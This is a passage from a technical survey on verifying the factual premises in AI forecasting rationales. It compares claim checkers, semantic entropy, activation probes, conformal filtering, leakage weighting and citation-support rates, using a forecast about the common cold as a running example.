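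Many rationales also contain citations, and a checker has to work out which claims each citation covers, because writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. *DEER* (2025) has a model trace each uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on, then tests it against their sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) pairs each claim with each source cited for it and reports the share of pairs in which the source supports the claim. A true claim with one good citation and two irrelevant ones scores one out of three, so this score measures the quality of the citations more than the truth of the text.

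### Verdicts, and why "not found" does not mean false

Once the checker has some evidence, it needs at least three possible verdicts. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) checks a claim against a single document, which can support the claim, contradict it, or not contain it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses "Right", "Wrong" and "Unknown" for claims that a checker looks up on the web, and requires the checker to record its evidence and reasoning with each verdict. It counts a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content as "Wrong".

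Many evaluations then merge the last two verdicts. Bergeron and colleagues label both contradicted and missing claims "hallucinated", and Huang and colleagues label both contradictory and inconclusive claims "unsupported". This makes scoring easier, but it hides the distinction that matters most to somebody deciding whether to correct a forecast, because they should remove a contradicted premise but may only need a better search for one without a source.

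A search can miss evidence because the query uses the wrong words, or because the evidence is in a table, behind a paywall or spread over two papers. SAFE's results give some idea of how often this happens with difficult material. When Huang and colleagues ran it on claims from long research reports, it recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. It rejected the rest, apparently mostly because snippet-based checkers tend to label claims "unsupported" when the search doesn't return the right passage.

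Failing to find support for a claim is stronger evidence against it when the sources searched would normally contain that support. Suppose a rationale cites a Phase 3 trial of a cold vaccine. Large trials normally appear in public registries, so a careful registry search that finds no such trial is good evidence against the claim. If the claim is that some experts were pessimistic in late 2025, a failed search is very weak evidence against it, because they may have said so somewhere the search missed, such as a podcast.

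### How accurate the checkers are

To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers need claims they already know to be right or wrong, and these are hard to obtain for research reports. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many of the errors.

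Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review verdicts and evidence from automated checkers, in three rounds, and change their own verdicts when the evidence was better. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The final labels cover 944 claims from 20 reports, of which 621 form the test set. These are some of the results on that set:

| Checker | Underlying model | Accuracy | Supported claims recognised | "Supported" verdicts that were right |
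|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

FIRE keeps searching until it is confident of a verdict. Huang and colleagues adapted GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent, to check claims. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then queries each document for details the summary may have left out. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

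Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these checkers. About 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that approved every claim would be more accurate than SAFE. Judging from the table, SAFE caught roughly four-fifths of the unsupported claims, about as many as DeepFact-Eval did with GPT-5, but it also rejected most of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and approved roughly three-quarters of the unsupported claims. A checker like SAFE wastes readers' time with false alarms, while one like GPT-Researcher gives them false reassurance.

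There are reasons to discount DeepFact-Eval's lead. SAFE's designers intended it for simpler facts than those in research reports. More importantly, DeepFact-Eval supplied the verdicts that the specialists reviewed in two of the three rounds, so it influenced the labels later used to grade it. Its verdicts matched the published labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time on two older datasets that it did not help to build. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to faulty labels and estimate its true accuracy on those datasets at 93% to 95%. That may be right, but it is their own assessment. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

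Checking claims can also be expensive. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a rationale with 25 checkable claims would cost $29, while the forecast about colds cost $8 to make. Checking ten related claims together reduced the price to $0.21 per claim, but it also reduced accuracy to 76.3%.

Models that check claims make many mistakes even when given the right document. Bergeron and colleagues compare models on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common, as Rahman and colleagues point out, and balanced accuracy avoids this problem. Guessing scores 50%, while the best model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 77.6%. MiniCheck, a specialised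 checker with about a fifth as many parameters, reached 77.4%. Most of the figures come from a public leaderboard, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

The averages combine very different scores from individual datasets. Qwen3-32B scored 90.0% on one dataset but 60.2% on ExpertQA, where no model scored above 60.9%. Incorrect labels may partly explain the low ExpertQA scores, since experts who re-examined disputed claims from that dataset for Huang and colleagues often agreed with DeepFact-Eval rather than the published label.

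### Archives and the open web

A checker can search a collection that somebody maintains, the open web, or both. The main differences for premises in forecasts are roughly these:

| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | Narrow: only what an agency measures | Follows a release calendar; agencies revise old figures | High, if the checker uses the right series and version |
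| Dated news archive | Broad for public events, thin for technical detail | Hours or days | Depends on the outlet; the date shows what people knew and when |
| Knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) | Good for offices, dates and ownership, poor for arguments | Depends on the editors | Easy to query, but an entry may lack a good source |
| Open web | By far the broadest | Often immediate | Very uneven; pages copy one another and change after publication |

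The best source depends on the premise. An unemployment rate should come from the agency that publishes it, because a news article may quote a first release that has since been revised. A new fund's launch plans may appear only on its website. Five web pages that repeat the same press release are one source, but a checker that counts matching snippets may treat them as five.

A sensible compromise is to search trusted collections first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first answers from memory and stops there if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it identifies the subject of the question and searches specialist archives, then searches the open web only if it finds no well-supported answer in them. If the web doesn't provide one either, the system returns an apology instead of an answer.

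Haque and colleagues tested this on 650 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. A larger model compared the system's answers with those the small model gave from memory. The system's win rate was highest, at 83.7%, on questions about who held a position between certain dates. The comparison shows that the whole system gives better answers than the small model's memory, but testing whether the archives are better than the open web would require a version of the system without the archives.

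The system also had a persistent weakness with questions that contained a false premise. It sometimes found related material and answered as if the premise were true. A forecasting question such as "Will the second trial of this vaccine succeed?" could cause the same error if there was no first trial. The checker should therefore extract claims from the question as well as from the rationale.

### Base rates, trends and causes

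A matching sentence in a source is often enough to confirm a date or the size of a fund, but the claims that most affect a forecast usually need more than that.

**Base rates.** Suppose a rationale uses 30% as its starting point, on the grounds that 3 of the last 10 threats to call an early election led to one. The checker has to verify the count of ten threats as well as the three elections. If the forecaster missed two other threats that didn't lead to elections, the rate is 3/12, or 25%. Searching for each case on the forecaster's list won't reveal missing cases, so the checker needs a rule for what counts as a threat and has to build its own list, preferably from an archive that covers the whole period. The forecaster should also state its reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison), so that a reader can see whether it includes threats by other governments in other decades.

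**Trends.** According to the forecast about colds, rhinovirus infections dropped only modestly during lockdowns and rebounded immediately. To check this, a reader needs to know the country, the months compared and what the series measures. The number of positive tests can fall because fewer people are ill or fewer get tested. The share of tests that are positive can rise while infections fall, if people with mild cases stop coming to clinics. If a checker finds only the words "modest decline" in a paper about one city, much of the claim is still unconfirmed.

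To check a claim about causes, the checker has to look at the design of the study, including what the comparison group was and what else changed at the same time. A page that reports both a lockdown and a small fall in infections does not show that the lockdown caused the fall, or that stronger measures would fail. The checker should also be careful with null results, because "no significant reduction" means that the data did not rule out zero effect, and they may not have ruled out a useful effect either.

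In all of these cases, a claim that draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence may be supported by some of them and still be stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

One method uses two agents to search the documents that a report cites. One agent collects passages that support a conclusion, and the other collects passages that limit or contradict it. A model groups the passages by topic, and a model acting as judge then scores how much the claim overstates the evidence, from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially stronger than the evidence.

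Singha Roy and colleagues applied this to seven systems on four sets of research questions. Depending on the set, 25% to 27% of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These are current systems, so better models have not eliminated the problem. The rates depend on a model's judgment, and the agents read only the documents that each report cited, so they could not find contrary evidence elsewhere. The reports weren't forecasts, but a forecast's rationale also compresses many sources into a few confident sentences, as when it reduces 212 sources to four points.

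### Three claims from the forecast about colds

These verdicts apply the procedure to three factual claims in the rationale that Astral Codex Ten published:

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept's roadmap puts commercial products 5 to 7 or more years away | Intercept's launch post, *Ending respiratory infections* | Supported |
| A 2025 randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections | The trial in long-term care by Shoubridge and colleagues | Supported for the main outcome only |
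| The US lacks routine population-wide surveillance of colds | None attached to the claim in the published text | Unsupported so far; may well be true |

The first verdict covers only what the launch post contains, not whether Intercept will keep to its timetable.

The second is a mild case of smoothing, since the trial's other results don't all point the same way. Someone who read only the rationale would think the trial counted against ultraviolet light more clearly than it did. Adding "on its main outcome" would correct this, and might raise the probability slightly if the system had relied on the trial.

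The third claim is that something does not exist, which is harder to document. A search for "no population-wide surveillance of colds" might find nothing even if the claim is true, because agencies describe the programmes they run. The best evidence would be a complete list of national surveillance programmes with none that tracks colds across the whole population. A laboratory network that reports positive tests would not contradict the claim, because it covers only people who get tested.

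The score depends on how these verdicts are combined. A strict checker would give one out of three, a lenient one would give two, and one that left out unresolved claims could report 100%. None of the three claims is known to be false, so a reader who saw only the strict score of 33% would think much worse of the rationale than it deserves.

### Which claims move the forecast?

A score that counts every claim equally gives a wrong founding date the same weight as a wrong trial result. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) instead weight claims by their effect on the forecast. They study temporal leakage, in which a forecaster tested on past questions receives information from after the supposed forecast date, but the same weighting could be used for other defects.

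One procedure splits a rationale into claims and estimates when each one first became public. A claim counts as a leak if that was after the forecast date. To reduce the number of web searches, the procedure sorts claims into nine types. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of justices on the US Supreme Court, pass automatically. Claims about the question's outcome or its consequences fail automatically. For the other five types, which include measurements and events, a model judges whether the estimated date is plausible and searches the web if the date is doubtful.

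The weight of each claim is its Shapley value, which comes from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For claim i in a rationale with n claims, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other claims, |S| is the number of claims in S, and v(S) is a score for the forecast that the model makes when it sees only the claims in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when claim i joins the set. The first bracket makes the result an average over every order in which the claims could arrive.

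Suppose there are two claims, A and B, and the score is 0 with neither, 0.2 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.5 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Adding B raises the score by 0.1 or 0.3, so B's value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.5, the total that the claims contribute together. The number of possible sets of claims doubles with each added claim, so 15 claims would need 32,768 forecasts. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets when there are more than eight claims.

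Their leakage measure is the share of the total weight that belongs to leaked claims:

leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaked and 0 otherwise. If only A had leaked in the example, leakage would be 0.3/0.5, or 60%, although A is only one of two claims.

Zhang and colleagues also built a forecaster, TimeSPEC, that tries to keep leaked claims out. It works as follows:

1. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
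2. A supervisor extracts the claims and checks their dates.
3. If any claim fails, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft.
4. The supervisor checks the new draft.
5. A final step produces the forecast from the question and the validated claims only.

They compared it with three simpler methods on 1,942 questions whose outcomes might have been in the models' training data. Each cell gives leakage, then accuracy, both in percent. Accuracy here means 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

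| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information | 5.2 / 80.5 | 2.7 / 86.8 | 1.0 / 83.9 |
| Instruction and claim check, no search | 1.6 / 79.9 | 1.7 / 86.8 | 0.8 / 84.0 |
| Date-limited search, no claim check | 13.1 / 85.4 | 8.9 / 87.8 | 4.7 / 84.2 |
| TimeSPEC: search and claim check | 1.8 / 83.9 | 1.0 / 87.4 | 0.8 / 83.9 |

For Qwen, adding the claim check to the search cut leakage from 13.1% to 1.8% but also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points (the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161). Zhang and colleagues conclude that search and claim checking are both necessary. Qwen's results fit this conclusion well, but Claude's don't, because its four accuracy figures lie within 0.3 points of one another and it did as well with the claim check alone as with the full system.

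The drop in performance also depended on the subject. In a smaller test with Qwen, adding the claim check to the search lowered performance on US Supreme Court cases only from 0.835 to 0.818, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For basketball players' salaries it fell from 0.889 to 0.695, because the search had been returning the contracts the model was supposed to predict.

Zhang and colleagues compute the Shapley values by showing the model a set of claims and asking for a new forecast. This measures how much a claim can move a forecast when the model reads it as evidence. But if the model chose its original forecast first and wrote the reasons afterwards, a claim could have a large Shapley value without having influenced that forecast.

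### A test of dates, and a test of truth

TimeSPEC calls a claim "validated" when it judges that someone could have known it on the forecast date, so a validated claim may still be false. The supervisor's instructions describe its task as "not factual truth checking". If a model invents a trial and plausibly dates it to 2015, the trial can pass the date check for a forecast set in 2018. The prompts tell the model not to fabricate evidence, but no later step checks whether it complied.

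In Zhang and colleagues' example, the basketball player Kevin Durant signed for about $41.1 million a year in 2019. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million, which the paper describes as approximately the maximum that league rules allowed a veteran of ten or more years. Under the simplest method, the model's rationale gave the same maximum as about $39.9 million. The date check accepted the claims behind both figures, though the two are hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues present TimeSPEC's error as the one an honest forecaster would have made without knowing the contract, but some of it may have come from a wrong premise about the salary rules.

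A test of truth could keep the same formula and set ℓᵢ to 1 when reliable evidence contradicts a claim. The result would be the share of the forecast's support that comes from false premises, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. Several other things would have to change:

- Definitions and stable facts could no longer pass without a search, since a model can get these wrong too. Even for dates the shortcut is risky: in the paper's worked example, three events from August 2018 carry the label for timeless definitions and so skip the search.
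- The checker would need to read what a source reports as well as when it appeared.
- Claims with no evidence either way would need their own category. Counting them as false would penalise obscure premises, and counting them as true would reward inventions that nobody can trace.

Removing leaked claims makes a forecaster look less accurate on past questions, because many of those claims are true and reveal the answer, whereas removing false claims might improve the forecast by taking away bad evidence. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how large any improvement would be.

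### Removing claims until an error target is met

Checkers usually give each claim a score, and someone has to set a cut-off for accepting it. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto, among others, developed conformal factuality, which sets the cut-off using examples with known answers. The user chooses a target, such as a 90% chance that an answer contains no false claims, and the method removes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

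The calibration works like this. Take 50 questions for which people have marked each claim in the model's answers as true or false. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. Then sort the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and, for a 90% target, use the 46th, because (50 + 1) × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. For a new question of the same kind, the method guarantees that

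P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 0.9

The guarantee applies to whole answers, on average over many questions. It does not mean that each claim has a 90% chance of being true, or that every kind of question reaches the target.

It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question is like another draw from the pool that supplied the calibration questions. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by calibrating the method on claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers free of false claims could then fall below the target, particularly when the target was high, and the shortfall was significant on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods stayed on target, but only by discarding many more true claims, and they were not reliable when the model changed.

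In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left far more answers empty. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

Forecasting makes both problems worse. New questions concern new events, often in fields that the calibration set did not cover, and their premises may contain different kinds of errors. A cut-off that works for premises about elections may be too low for premises about drug trials. A developer could recalibrate often with recent rationales from the same system, but someone would have to determine whether each claim in them is true, which is slow and, judging by the specialists' 60.8%, unreliable. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the reference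 texts they gave their models contained the answer, but a forecaster has to find its own texts.

Filtering the rationale also leaves the probability unchanged until the system forecasts again. In the forecast about colds, a very strict target might remove all four of the system's points. The rationale would then meet the target but give the reader no reasons.

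## What can be detected without looking anything up?

Checking every claim against sources costs money, and a search that finds nothing does little to show whether the claim is true. Some cheaper tests use only a language model. If a model has invented a detail, it may give a different one when someone repeats the question. Its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, may also differ from those behind a remembered fact. Both tests give only indirect evidence about whether a claim is true, because they concern the model's certainty.

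### Asking again and comparing the answers

SelfCheckGPT (Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, 2023) is the usual starting point. It sends the model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and tests whether the new answers support each statement in the original answer. As *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) explains, the idea is that facts tend to recur across the answers, while inventions vary or contradict one another.

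For a long text, the simplest version splits the original into atomic claims and compares each one with the whole of every new answer. The score of a claim s is

c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s)

where m is the number of new answers and η(yⱼ, s) is the probability that answer yⱼ implies the claim, as estimated by a model that specialises in such judgments. If eight of ten new answers clearly imply a claim and two clearly don't, it scores about 0.8. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared this method with more elaborate ones and found that it did as well or better.

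Those tests used encyclopedic answers, and forecasts are harder to compare across runs. A rationale with room for four points may leave out a true premise because the model chose other reasons, which would lower the premise's score. Scoring could instead count the answers that do not contradict the premise, but then an invention that appears only once would also pass. Asking about each premise directly avoids the problem and is much cheaper than repeating the forecast. Ten runs of the forecast about colds would have cost about $80.

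The model should answer each question without seeing the rationale. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* shows that false sentences tend to be followed by more false sentences, so a model that has just read a claim it made up may well repeat it.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before they measure how much they vary. They look for "confabulations", statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method has three steps:

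1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. The simplest estimate of p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in that group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well as an estimate from the model's word probabilities.

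As an example, take the French trial of germicidal ultraviolet light, which according to its protocol involves 12 nursing homes. Suppose someone asks a model ten times how many homes are taking part. Five answers mean 12 (some say "12" and some "a dozen"), three mean 8 and two mean 20. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30. A score of 1.03 suggests that the model's answers for this figure are unreliable. The score doesn't show which answer is right, so a rationale that correctly gave 12 would be as suspect as one that gave 20.

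The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. The same problem would arise if one answer gave unemployment as 4.2% and another as "about 4%", so the checker needs to decide in advance how much rounding to allow.

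Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten single-sentence answers per question. Its average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.790. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. For longer texts, they turned each claim into questions, sampled three fresh answers to each question and averaged the entropies. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

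### Classifiers that read activations

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues extended the method to long texts in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had models write detailed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, labelled the names, dates, citations and similar details in them. They then trained a probe to predict those labels from the activations.

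Once trained, the probe scores each word as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. It needs no searches at that stage, although its training depended on many. Obeso and colleagues counted details with insufficient evidence as hallucinated, so the probe was trained to flag unsupported details as well as false ones.

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. "Caught" is the share of hallucinated details that a method flags when it also flags 10% of the supported details.

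| Method | General topics: AUROC | Caught | Medical topics: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own words) | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes are clearly better, but they would still raise many false alarms. If a text contained 100 such details and 10 were hallucinated, the best probe would flag about 7 of the 10 and 9 of the other 90. The labels are also unreliable. On passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

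A more serious limitation for forecasts is that the probes are meant to detect invented names, dates and similar details, while many errors are false claims about how real things are related. For example, a rationale might give the correct year and treatment for a real trial of ultraviolet light but report the wrong result. That error could easily matter more to the forecast than a wrong date.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of judging whole claims, using Llama 3 8B. SelfCheckGPT, which compared each claim with 20 new answers, reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, and a probe reached 74.4%. Training the model further on labelled claims, with explanations and related questions, raised its balanced accuracy to 79.6%. Without this extra training, telling the model to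 reason before judging each claim gave 74.9% and required no labelled data. Word probabilities did no better than chance. Qin and colleagues think this is because the probability of a long claim depends on its phrasing as well as on its truth.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, is less encouraging. It compares 16 methods on 17 datasets, using four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the tasks resemble parts of writing a rationale. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 on answers written from retrieved documents, and only 0.67 to 0.70 on summaries. A classifier on activations came first in seven of these eight tests. Semantic entropy, with five samples, scored between 0.51 and 0.61. It was probably at a disadvantage because the study judged each response as a whole, and semantic entropy works most naturally on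 single statements.

Many forecasters run on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot access. Outsiders could instead run the finished rationale through an open model and probe that model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues applied probes to text from other models, the AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, but the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the relevant knowledge. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the AUROC could fall further on a frontier model's rationale.

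### Past figures and future events

The number of nursing homes in the French trial is already fixed, so if a model's answers to a clear question about it vary, the model hasn't reliably learned the number. Answers about the future can also vary because nobody knows the outcome yet. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a broad antiviral nasal spray will first go on sale in the United States. Three answers give 2031, three give 2033, two give 2036 and two give a date after 2040. The semantic entropy is about 1.37, higher than for the nursing homes, but none of the answers is a hallucination. A good forecaster should consider several dates. Ten answers of "2033" would have an entropy of zero but would be overconfident.

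Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the process and would remain even for someone who knew everything knowable today. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not separate the two. This hardly matters for a past figure, because a reader who knows the answer is fixed can attribute variation in the model's answers to limited information. For a future event, the score combines both kinds of uncertainty.

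These methods should therefore be used to check a forecast's premises, not its final probability. If FutureSearch's system had returned 7% for colds in all ten runs, this would show that the number was stable, but not that it was right. If the runs had ranged from 2% to 30%, a donor would have good reason to distrust any single one, but the variation would not make any statement of fact false. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities on related questions are consistent is a separate test.

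Web search complicates the test even for premises. If the prompt contains the same articles each time, the model will probably copy the same figure from them, whether or not the figure is right. If the checker removes the articles, the model may fail to reproduce a recent fact that the rationale reported correctly. Intercept's timetable, for example, was probably too new for a model to know from memory. Repeated questions are most useful for premises that the model supplied from memory. None of the experiments described here used forecasts, so we don't yet know how well the methods work on rationales.

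### False beliefs that a model repeats

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

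The scores are low largely because Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. The probe results are more informative. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of questions, it scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. The activations seem to carry some sign of a repeated error, though a weaker one.

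In a comparison of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. These models are well behind today's best, but if the pattern has continued, repeated sampling misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

A test that measures the entropy of repeated answers can miss errors about facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. A model may give a central bank's old interest rate ten times out of ten and pass with an entropy of zero. In the tiered system that Haque and colleagues built, a false answer given with such confidence would never reach the search stage.

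A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that read the first model's answer through a second model's activations, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. A checker without access to activations could ask a model from another developer the same question. Agreement would still be weak evidence about recent events, since both models' training data may end before those events.

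### Contradictions that online text could not settle

Repeated sampling can also expose errors in claims that a search cannot settle. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a description, and a program removes one detail from a sentence and asks the model to fill the gap again. The program then asks a model, in a separate call, whether the two versions contradict each other. If they do, we know without a source that at least one is false. For example, ChatGPT gave the birth date of the computer scientist William T. Freeman as 15 August 1955 and then as 1960, but he was born in 1957. Both versions were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

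Mündler and colleagues found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. They then searched Wikipedia and the web by hand, and could not find text that verified or refuted the information for 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions and 27.5% of GPT-4's. These results are dated, since they come from the March 2023 versions of the models. The 35.2% measures how often people found no usable evidence online. Later papers sometimes cite it as the share of errors that retrieval-based checks miss, but Mündler and colleagues did not run an automatic checker on the contradictions.

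It is still good evidence that repeated questioning and looking claims up catch different errors. Asking the model again may reveal an invented detail about an obscure trial, because the detail may change between answers even if nothing online contradicts it. An outdated interest rate may stay the same in every answer, but a checker would find the error at once on the central bank's website. A checker should therefore look up an important premise even if the model repeats it every time, and question the model again if the search finds nothing.

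## Does retrieving sources before forecasting prevent unsupported claims?

Retrieving sources before forecasting doesn't prevent unsupported claims, because a model can still misreport what it reads, add details from memory, or repeat a source's errors. Retrieval does give the model information too recent to have been in its training data, and it often improves the forecast.

### From a question to a probability

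Designs vary a great deal. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a range from models that answer from the prompt alone to research agents that keep searching the open web. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, set out a typical process, based on a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and colleagues:

1. A model turns the question into several search queries.
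2. A search engine returns articles published before the forecast date.
3. The model rates the relevance of each article and keeps the best ones.
4. It summarises the articles it has kept.
5. It reasons in writing and states a probability, and repeats this several times.
6. A program takes the median of the probabilities.

Newer systems search in a less fixed order. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on one of them, several agents work separately, and each chooses its next query based on the results of its previous one. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs more searches to resolve them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt this system from its published description, with ten agents and up to six searches each. They also rebuilt a system from xAI that simply averages eight independent forecasts by the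 company's Grok model.

Averaging works well when separate forecasts make different mistakes. If all ten agents read the same wrong figure, the average will reflect it too.

An unsupported claim can enter at several points. The examples below are invented, but each could occur in a forecast like the one about colds:

| Where | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing relevant comes back, and the model fills the gap | No page gives the cost of fitting ultraviolet lamps in schools, so the model supplies a figure |
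| Selection and summary | The model misreads a passage | "No significant reduction" becomes "no effect" |
| Reasoning | The model adds something from memory | An old count of vaccine candidates appears beside a 2026 source |
| Citation | The cited page does not support the sentence | A claim about FDA approval times carries a link to Intercept's launch post |
| The source itself | The page is false | A news site reports a trial that never took place |

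### How often citations support their sentences

Citations from research agents usually lead to a relevant page, but often the page does not support the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a set of 130. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then fetched the cited pages, and a model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. These are some of the results, in percent:

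| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who only glances at the linked pages would think these reports are much better sourced than they are. Newer versions did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

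The last column doesn't measure how many claims are true, because a sentence failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which penalizes writers who add remarks of their own. The judge was a model, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

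Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on a 2025 benchmark ranged from 78% to 94%. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and standards, so DRACO's lower scores don't show that agents have become worse.

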